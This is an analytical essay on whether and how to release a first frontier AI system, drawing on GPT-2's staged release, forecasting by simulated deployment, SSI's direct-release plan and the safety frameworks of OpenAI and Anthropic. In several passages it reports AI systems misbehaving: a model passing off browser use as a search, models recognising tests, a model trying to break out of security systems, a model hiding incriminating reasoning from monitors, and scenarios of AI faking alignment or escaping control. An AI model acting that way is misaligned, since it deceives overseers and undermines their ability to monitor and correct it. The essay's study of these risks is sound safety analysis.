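# Deciding whether to release an AI system when no weaker version was released before it

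## What a first release lacks

AI companies usually release a model and then, some months later, a stronger one. By then people have used the weaker model in many ways, some have tried hard to make it misbehave, and the developer has logs of what happened. Much of the argument that the stronger model is safe enough is based on those logs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, lists lessons from other deployed models and monitoring after release among the inputs to the company's risk assessments.

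A first release is the first time a developer offers a system to anyone outside the organisation, when no weaker version has been released before. Such a system lacks a track record, meaning logs and other evidence about its safety from real use of it or of closely related systems.

### Release, deployment and staging

People often use "release" and "deployment" interchangeably, but here release means outside access, and internal deployment means use of a system by its developer's staff, or inside the developer's infrastructure, before any release. Legal usage varies. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, a model counts as deployed only once a third party can use, modify or copy it, and internal use is dealt with separately. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial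 release.

Staff use produces evidence, but of a limited kind. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and that internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or independent analysis that a released product gets.

"Staged release" is ambiguous. In 2019 it meant releasing weaker versions of a system before the strongest one, which is capability staging. The forum post *Staged release* observes that the phrase has no precise definition now that most leading models run on their developers' servers, and that it can also mean starting with few users or few permitted uses. This second kind, access staging, works with a single finished system. A developer can use either kind of staging without the other.

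| | Access staging | No access staging |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability staging** | Weaker versions go out first, and a few partners try the strongest before the public does | Weaker versions go out first, and each is open to everyone from its first day |
| **No capability staging** | The strongest system goes out first, to a few vetted users | The strongest system goes out first, to everyone |

A developer with no weaker version to offer can still give its one system to fifty vetted users, monitor their use, and then widen access. This provides direct evidence about the system itself, which a weaker version cannot. But the developer must decide whether to give those first users access before any of that evidence exists. Staged access can also fail if the system leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the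 learned numbers that let anyone run a model) later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

The best-documented case of capability staging is GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write). OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated spam, so at first it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The 355 million version followed in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains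 that OpenAI staged the release because text tends to become more coherent as models grow, so findings from the small versions could guide decisions about the large ones.

In May, OpenAI had fairly little evidence. It judged the second version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already build something similar. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said these results made it more cautious. Software for detecting machine-written text had an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, in percent, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or better.

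In November, OpenAI reported average credibility scores, out of ten, of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but no sign of anyone building tools for it. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups would be much harder to detect.

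Less of this came from releasing the small versions than one might expect. From May onwards, OpenAI shared the two largest models with outside partners, and the Cornell and Middlebury studies came from those partnerships. That is access staging, which could have gone ahead without releasing the small versions publicly. The public releases did show ordinary uses (writing aids, code completion, chatbots) and no visible harmful ones. But the lack of visible harm is weak evidence about the full model, because spammers may ignore a small model that writes too incoherently, yet still use a larger one.

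The detection work gives a rough measure of how poorly findings can transfer from one model to another. In a test where guessing would score 50%, OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest. Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on small models' text did worse on large models' text. The four models were trained the same way and differed mainly in size.

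The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, said in 2019 that releasing GPT-2 in stages did little good because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release partly to provide a full test case.

### What earlier releases supply

The most obvious thing a first release lacks is data on failure rates in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI now forecasts these rates. The company samples recent conversations with a released model, deletes the model's last reply, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often the new replies go wrong. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5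 series. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The method also cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, which excludes many of the worst things a model could do.

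A developer with no users has no conversations of its own to replay, but it can use public ones. When OpenAI tried the method with the WildChat collection, the average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44, which is worse but still useful. In the same study, Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting without simulation, by assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as the model before it. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, this crude guess did about as well as the simulation, though it did worse on the behaviours whose rates changed most. The previous model's failure rates are therefore already a decent forecast for an incremental release, but a developer making a first release has no such rates to use.

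Earlier releases also expose misuse that nobody foresaw. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it had prepared mainly for political disinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of people trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Without an earlier release, a developer can list only the threats its staff and advisers imagine, and its tests and filters will have the same gaps.

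A first release also lacks a check on the tests themselves. A test score means little until someone has compared it with how the model behaved in use. Williams and colleagues could make that comparison because the GPT-5 models had been in use. OpenAI's standard test of this kind gives a new model prompts that earlier models handled badly. Among behaviours whose real rates changed by half or more, it predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Simulated deployment did so 92% of the time. To turn the standard test's scores into expected failure rates, the researchers had to fit a line through the scores and real rates of previous models. A developer making a first release has no real rates from previous models, so it cannot convert its scores this way.

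Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how a model behaves during tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of replayed traffic, and nearly all of the material from traditional test sets. Replayed traffic looks real because it comes from real conversations. A developer without such conversations has to rely on the kind of material that models recognise as a test.

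Safeguards such as filters, refusals and monitoring also earn trust through use, after outsiders have attacked them for months and the developer has fixed what failed. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's outputs to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. Anthropic planned to learn from use in this way by trying new safeguards on a less risky model before opening systems like its Claude Mythos Preview to the public. A developer that has not released a model should hire people to attack its safeguards, but it can only guess how a few dozen paid attackers compare with everyone else.

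The last thing a first release lacks is time for the rest of the world to adapt. With GPT-2, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, to prepare for misuse and for society to adapt. If the strongest version comes first, schools, banks and software maintainers have to deal with its full capabilities on the day they learn it exists. This is the only item on the list that other companies can supply. If a rival's similar model has been available for a year, people have already done most of their adapting.

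### No releases, or a large jump

Two different kinds of developer can lack a useful record. One has released nothing. Its staff can read published research and borrow public chats, and if its system only matches what competitors already sell, the competitors' experience is a fair guide to what users will ask for and what criminals will attempt. That experience is a poorer guide to the habits the model has acquired from the newcomer's own training. The best evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models, as OpenAI acknowledges. A company such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., founded in 2024 with the plan of making superintelligence its first product, would be in a worse position, because all the evidence it could borrow would concern far weaker systems.

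The other developer has products, logs and filters tested in real use, and has now trained a model far more capable than the ones behind those products. How far the earlier models count as weaker versions of the new one depends on how much of the evidence from them carries over. Evidence that a model was too weak to do harm does not carry over at all. Knowledge of what people ask for probably carries over best, although OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match the way people use a more capable model.

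OpenAI answers this worry in *How we think about safety and alignment* by describing AI progress as continuous. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which the company calls iterative deployment. It attributes its caution over GPT-2 to its older belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who took part in the GPT-2 decision, disputes that history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports his view that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that nobody had premised it on a leap. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Trager's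 point seems the important one here, because it holds whichever account of 2019 is right. But a developer learns how big a jump it has made mainly from tests before release, and without an earlier release it lacks the track record that would show whether to trust those tests.

Developers' safety policies address jumps in capability by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of harm that a decision-maker will accept. The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 sets a size (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) but no probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A safety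 case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. When a model is the latest in a line of similar ones, the writers of its safety case can rely on counts of what went wrong with the previous one, but for a first release they need other evidence.

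## Choosing between a weaker version first, waiting and direct release

A developer can often lower the stakes of its first release by releasing a weaker version before its strongest system is ready. The weaker version can be a smaller model or a copy saved partway through training, and it gives the developer a track record before the strong system is released. Alternatively, the developer can release nothing until researchers or governments are better prepared, or it can release the strong system directly. People defend all three options on safety grounds, so they disagree less about how much safety matters than about what makes a system safe.

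### Direct release and market pressure

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) made the clearest public commitment to direct release. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that the founders promised superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts in nearly every field, would be their whole product plan. SSI's website describes the company as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product".

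Sutskever's main argument was about market pressure. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* quotes him telling Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else before its first product, and so would not get stuck in a "competitive rat race". A company in that race has to respond to its rivals' launches. If a worrying test result calls for three more weeks of work, it may lose customers during the delay, which is not a risk for a company that has none yet.

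In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI's disadvantage in computing power for research was much smaller than its funding suggested. SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals, but he said they were spending much of their money on running models for customers, sales staff and research into product features. Patel was doubtful, citing estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

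SSI is only partly insulated from the market. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that a company without a product has no revenue, so investors must bear all the costs. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. Investors may well be more patient than customers. But while a company with ten products can cancel one, a company with a single product depends entirely on one release decision. Direct release seems to postpone commercial pressure until that decision, when it could do the most damage.

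Sutskever's own position has changed. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe" and gave two reasons the plan might change: superintelligence might take a long time, and there is value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. Sutskever argued that people may find an essay about a future AI interesting, but watching one at work affects them in a way no essay can. Over the previous year, Sutskever had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and said, with some hedging, that this might change the company's plans.

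Sutskever also said that even a direct route would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. This is access staging without capability staging. He had in mind a system like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by trial and error. Such a system would make the two kinds of staging harder to distinguish, because it would start out weak at most jobs and improve as people used it. Tests done before release would also become less informative, since after six months of learning the system would differ somewhat from the one that passed them.

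SSI has still released nothing. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) that would raise its computing power about tenfold, and the announcement again called it a "straight-shot" lab. On August 26, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected a first language model by early the following week. Sutskever did not comment, and no launch followed. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, found no model, product or paper as of November 14, and no news of a release had appeared by early December. SSI has therefore provided an argument for direct release but no evidence yet about how one turns out.

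### Weaker versions first

OpenAI favours going step by step because it believes progress is continuous, so developers can apply lessons from each system to the next. In that case, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a sudden leap were coming, developers could only practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI notes that people who expected a leap thought ChatGPT's launch set safety back, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

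OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. SSI may learn little from its rivals' experience, since it says its technical approach differs from everyone else's. OpenAI also expects that some future model may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might then limit the model to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI had developed while keeping the AI itself in-house. The second option could provide some of the AI's benefits without releasing it. For example, if an unreleased system designed a drug, the drug could go through ordinary clinical trials.

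The argument from steady progress is incomplete, because progress can be steady across the industry while one developer's users see a large jump if that developer withheld everything in between. Developers therefore partly choose whether their users see continuous progress, and OpenAI's contrast works better as a reason to release intermediate versions than as a prediction that the next release will be a small step.

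Patel made a broader case to Sutskever, saying he could not think of another branch of engineering in which people had made the end product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Planes crash less per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and fixed them. Patel saw no reason for superhuman AI to be different. He added that nobody yet knows how people will use it, and that gradual access would spread out its effects and give people time to prepare.

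These are good examples, but they share features that make failures easier to learn from. A plane crash is terrible for those on board, but it is hard to miss, and investigators, manufacturers and other airlines are still able to learn from it. The next plane is also much like the one that crashed. Many AI failures are similar, including bad medical advice, broken code and most fraud. Patel's argument is weaker for failures that nobody notices, or that are so large that nobody can correct them afterwards. The argument also supports learning from use in general, which a developer could do by releasing its strongest system to a few people. It favours releasing a weaker version first only if the strong system's early failures might be too harmful to learn from.

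Releasing a weaker version first could speed up SSI's competitors before SSI has finished the strong one, a risk that Patel's examples leave out. Sutskever expects that if one company releases a new kind of AI, others will not immediately know how to build it but will know that something different is possible and will start looking.

### Waiting, and what staff do in the meantime

The simplest way to wait is to finish a system, keep it from the public and test it until it passes. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that this can make things worse. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and humans lose control.

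According to the essay, if an AI takes over, either for goals no human shares or on behalf of a small group of people, the visible catastrophe will probably come after a public release. But that AI would have got its goals earlier, from a predecessor that the developer's staff used to automate AI research. If the predecessor had bad goals, it would already have been in a strong position to pass them on. Checks on the public release would then come too late, since the new AI might fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the developer to release such a useful system.

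Withholding a system from the public widens the gap between what the developer's staff can use and what everyone else can. Governments and outside researchers do not see what is coming, power concentrates in the company, and nobody outside can use the system for safety research or defence. The AI Futures Project thinks that giving access only to a few selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. It tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal deployment. It would prefer companies to publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, the reverse of the usual order.

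The essay gives several objections to its own view. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and the first models that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon may be worth holding back for that reason. A public model also helps rivals, who can use it in their own AI research or train their models on its outputs. The AI Futures Project calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, but guesses the benefits are larger. Delaying a release might also be a first step towards slowing everything else.

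The argument is especially strong for a direct-release company, where the gap between staff and public is widest. But it depends heavily on what the staff do with the system. If they use it to build its successor, withholding it from the public does not prevent the most dangerous use. If they keep it in a sealed test environment and stop further training, most of the argument no longer applies. The section on unreleased versions covers what staff use can reveal about a system's faults.

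A fuller form of waiting slows development as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for improving capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer wait. It proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In December, its researcher Eli Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's government seemed set on racing, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

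A single developer is much less able to wait. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes the competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. If a developer that is behind its rivals waits, people lose little because they can use the rivals' systems. If a developer that is ahead waits, it may only give a less careful company time to release first.

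### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would reject both direct release and OpenAI's approach. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before any AI could overpower humanity and the time after. People survive mistakes made before that point and can correct them, but a serious mistake after it may be final. All the experiments take place before that point, yet the methods have to work on the first attempt after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

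Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try" in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which argues that many of a superintelligence's problems will not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. One reason is that an AI with goals its developers dislike has nothing to gain by revealing those goals while the developers can still retrain it, so if it is patient, its logs would look the same as a well-meaning AI's. Another reason is that a weaker model may lack the opportunity to misbehave. If it cannot break out of its developer's servers, the fact that it never has is almost no evidence of what it would do if it could.

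In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, replied that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that the critical try has to succeed the first time with the claim that nobody can learn from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because researchers can build small examples of the failures they fear and see which remedies work. He worries more about institutions, because weak systems will not force anyone to solve the problem and companies may carry on without having solved it.

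Christiano seems right that developers can learn something from a weak system, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that they may learn least about the worst failures. Evaluation awareness in current models already gives some support to this worry. But the worry doesn't justify direct release, because a developer that skips the weaker version still faces a first critical try, with even less information. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

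### A worked example

Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a strong system brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it is unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is 2%. The expected value of direct release is

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = 98 − 200 = −102.

Never releasing the system is worth 0. Direct release has a lower expected value than that, even though it would turn out well 98 times in 100.

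Now suppose the developer releases a weaker version first. This costs 10 in delay and effort. If the strong system is unsafe, use of the weaker version reveals the fact with probability d, and the developer cancels the strong release. Otherwise the developer goes ahead. The expected loss falls from 200 to 200(1 − d), and the value of the whole plan is

98 − 10 − 200(1 − d) = 88 − 200(1 − d).

| Share of unsafe cases revealed (d) | Chance that the strong system is unsafe if the weaker version reveals nothing | Value of a weaker version first |
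|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90% | −102 |
| 0.50 | 1.01% | −12 |
| 0.56 | 0.89% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.41% | 48 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 88 |

A weaker version has to reveal only 5% of unsafe cases for releasing it first to match direct release, and even someone who largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might accept that it would. But it has to reveal 56% to match never releasing the strong system. Waiting is therefore the stronger alternative to releasing a weaker version first, and the disagreement over which of those two is better is largely about d, the share of unsafe cases the weaker version reveals. OpenAI and Patel write as though d is high, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it is low for the failures that matter most.

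The developer can also decline to release the strong system after a trial that finds no problem. With these numbers, releasing it is worthwhile only if the remaining chance that it is unsafe is below about 0.99%, which requires d to be at least 0.51. If d is lower, a reassuring trial should not change the decision, and the developer loses 10 without gaining anything.

The formula assumes that the weaker version never raises a false alarm and does no harm itself. False alarms reduce the value fairly little. If one in ten safe systems set off a false alarm, the value at d = 0.8 would fall from 48 to about 38. Harm from the weaker version matters more, because even a 0.5% chance that it caused the full loss of 10,000 would mean an expected loss of 50, which would wipe out the gain. Waiting carries the same expected loss if staff use of the withheld system has a 0.5% chance of causing the full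 loss, and staff face that risk before anyone has learned anything from the wait. The AI Futures Project worries about this risk.

The calculation can also include Sutskever's argument about market pressure. Competition may push a company that sells weaker versions to cut corners, making its strong system more likely to be unsafe. With d at 0.8, commercial pressure would have to raise the chance of an unsafe system from 2% to about 9% before releasing a weaker version first became as bad as direct release at 2%. That is a large increase, though not an absurd one. Both plans would then be worth about −102, and releasing nothing would be better.

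The value of d needed to justify releasing a weaker version first depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 10,000, d has to be about 0.96 before a weaker version beats never releasing. Many people would put the loss from human extinction far higher still, and then practically no unsafe case could go undetected. People who disagree about iterative deployment may therefore agree about d but disagree about how bad the worst case is.

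A single value of d also hides differences between kinds of failure. Suppose half the risk comes from misuse and half from hidden goals, and a weaker version would reveal 90% of the misuse risk but only 20% of the risk from hidden goals. The average is 0.55, and the value of the plan is −2. Releasing another weak version to learn about spam and fraud would barely help, because most of the remaining risk comes from hidden goals. The developer would do better to look for evidence about hidden goals directly.

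Nobody has measured d for a system much stronger than any in use. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's comparisons of successive GPT models, where findings carried over only in part. Those comparisons cover small steps and ordinary failures, so they probably overstate d for a large jump. Sutskever thinks much depends on understanding reliable generalisation, or how a system applies what it has learned to new situations. If SSI solved that problem, behaviour in mild conditions would predict behaviour in harsher ones, and weaker versions would become better guides to stronger ones. That could strengthen the case against SSI's original plan.

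### The value of being able to decide later

Unlike the developer in the example, a real developer can revisit a decision to wait and release the system next year, but it cannot always reverse a release. Even if it cuts off access to a system on its own servers, it cannot undo harm already done or recover copied weights.

In the 1970s, economists worked out what this asymmetry implies for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one choice is irreversible and better information may arrive later, the irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because making it gives up the chance to use that information. This holds even for someone who doesn't dislike risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that a decision-maker who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Economists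 call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Releasing now can be a mistake even when its expected value is positive, because the developer should compare it with the best plan that includes waiting. A safer system makes this clearer. Suppose the chance that it is unsafe is only 0.5%, with the same benefit and loss as before. Direct release is now worth 99.5 − 50 = 49.5. If waiting a year reduces the value by 10 but brings research that reveals 80% of unsafe cases, waiting is worth 99.5 − 10 − 10 = 79.5.

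The simplest version of this argument assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Whether that holds for AI is disputed. If Patel is right that safety comes mostly from use, a developer that releases nothing for a year accepts the drawbacks of delay and learns little. A small release that it can end at any time would then have more option value than waiting, because it produces information while leaving most choices open. But if better methods for examining a model's internal workings are a year away, the developer may learn more by waiting than it could from any weak version. It can also combine waiting with a small release, and some information will come from rivals' releases in either case.

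Waiting also does some irreversible harm, because people die for want of treatments that AI could have helped find. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm from delay, which the example set at 10 a year, should include such deaths. A developer that thinks the true figure is 40 should wait a year only if what it learns would prevent an expected loss of more than 40. In the example just given, a year's research would prevent an expected loss of exactly 40, so that developer would have no reason to prefer waiting to releasing at once.

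## Setting the acceptable level of risk

In the worked example, releasing the strong system was worthwhile only if the chance that it was unsafe was below about 0.99%. That figure came from an invented benefit and loss. A real developer seldom knows either with confidence, so it usually sets a limit in advance and checks whether the system falls within it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes developers' safety policies as protocols for keeping risk "at an acceptable level". The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give no number for that level, and all three rely in places on the developer's earlier models.

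### Three kinds of limit

To use a capability threshold, a developer needs a description of the dangerous ability, a test for it, and a reason to think the ability could lead to serious harm, but does not need to know how probable the harm is. Once a system is above the threshold, someone still has to decide, without help from the threshold, whether its safeguards are good enough. A capability limit can also be a ceiling. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

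A risk threshold needs a size of harm, a probability, a period or unit of use, and a way to estimate the risk. Readers cannot interpret "one in 10,000" without knowing whether it is per year, per release or per user.

The remaining option is to compare the new system with a reference system that people already accept. The reasoning can be put as a sum:

risk of the new system = risk of the reference system + effect of the differences.

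If the differences add no risk, the new system is acceptable because the old one was. This is by far the easiest limit to apply, because the developer does not need to know how dangerous either system is. An update with the same abilities and filters and slightly better refusals is a good candidate.

Without a reference system, a developer has nothing to compare the new system with, and so cannot show that the differences are harmless. A large jump in capability causes nearly the same problem. An older system exists, but most of the new system's risk now comes from the differences between the two, so the developer has to estimate that risk directly, which the comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

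Risk can also build up when each version is compared only with the one before it. If evaluators cannot detect increases smaller than 10%, each version could pass while being up to 10% riskier than the last. The tenth successor could then be about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

| Limit | What the developer needs | On a first release |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A dangerous ability, a test for it, and a route from ability to harm | Usable, but no real use has checked the tests |
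| Risk threshold | A harm, a probability, a period or unit of use, and an estimate | Easy to write down, very hard to estimate against |
| Comparison with a reference system | An accepted system and a full account of the differences | Fails, unless someone else's system is close enough |

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is mainly a set of capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law uses much lower figures, 50 people or $1 billion, and OpenAI adopts these in its separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) explains that the Frontier Governance Framework covers legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework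 remains the basis of the company's own approach.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, such as by giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. A model at the Critical threshold opens a route "with no ready precedent", such as by helping an expert to develop a pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either threshold, and also during development for a Critical one.

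A newcomer could apply most of OpenAI's approach. OpenAI runs automated tests with passing scores set in advance, then adds expert attacks or laboratory studies where needed. It tests versions of the model that almost never refuse requests, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model. It also compares the model's help with biology to the tools available in 2021, a baseline any developer can use because it doesn't depend on the developer's own products. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is a sensible rule for a first release, since it makes missing evidence count against the system.

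The framework depends more on earlier models for safeguards. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, and it ordinarily requires no additional ones for a model derived from one that stayed below the High threshold. A developer without earlier releases has no safeguards to reuse. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is also defined relative to past progress. A model reaches it by producing a generational improvement, like that from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

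In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that by September 1 there was direct evidence of this ability. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. OpenAI did not need an earlier model to conclude that this was Critical.

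The argument that Astra was nevertheless safe enough to release relied mostly on comparisons with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a test of very hard hacking tasks, run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also retested Astra with attacks that had worked in earlier testing. On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra had drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra compared unfavourably in one respect, because it was better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

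Without Sol for comparison, the 91.5% refusal rate becomes difficult to interpret. The model did not refuse the other 8.5% of requests, though filters and monitoring could still have stopped them. A developer making a first release would have to estimate how many real attacks might get through all the safeguards and how much harm they could do. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and so do not commit OpenAI to much.

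OpenAI has also changed its limits. According to Fortune (2025), it previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That scale is not directly comparable with the current High and Critical levels, because it scored risk after safeguards, whereas they describe abilities. But outsiders can no longer tell from the policy how much remaining risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

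On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a further revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called the framework obsolete. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is milder, calling for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework and brings together safeguards for training and release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

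A developer that plans to go straight to a powerful system should write the standard for its highest risk threshold before training starts, while there is no finished product waiting for release. Otherwise it could easily reach a level for which it has written no rules. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, and said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it defined many of the new requirements in the weeks around when it first suspected that Astra was Critical, while pausing some of the work.

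### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy used to rest on AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to adopt the next level's safeguards, and it had promised not to go ahead without adequate ones. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that promise and stopped using the levels as the policy's main structure. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are with their safeguards in place. It also separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

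When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the model's abilities and tendencies change the report's analysis. Anthropic first did this in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the previous report. Anthropic judged the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible", since Mythos was more capable but had an effectively similar risk profile. It judged the risk from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, to be very low but higher than before.

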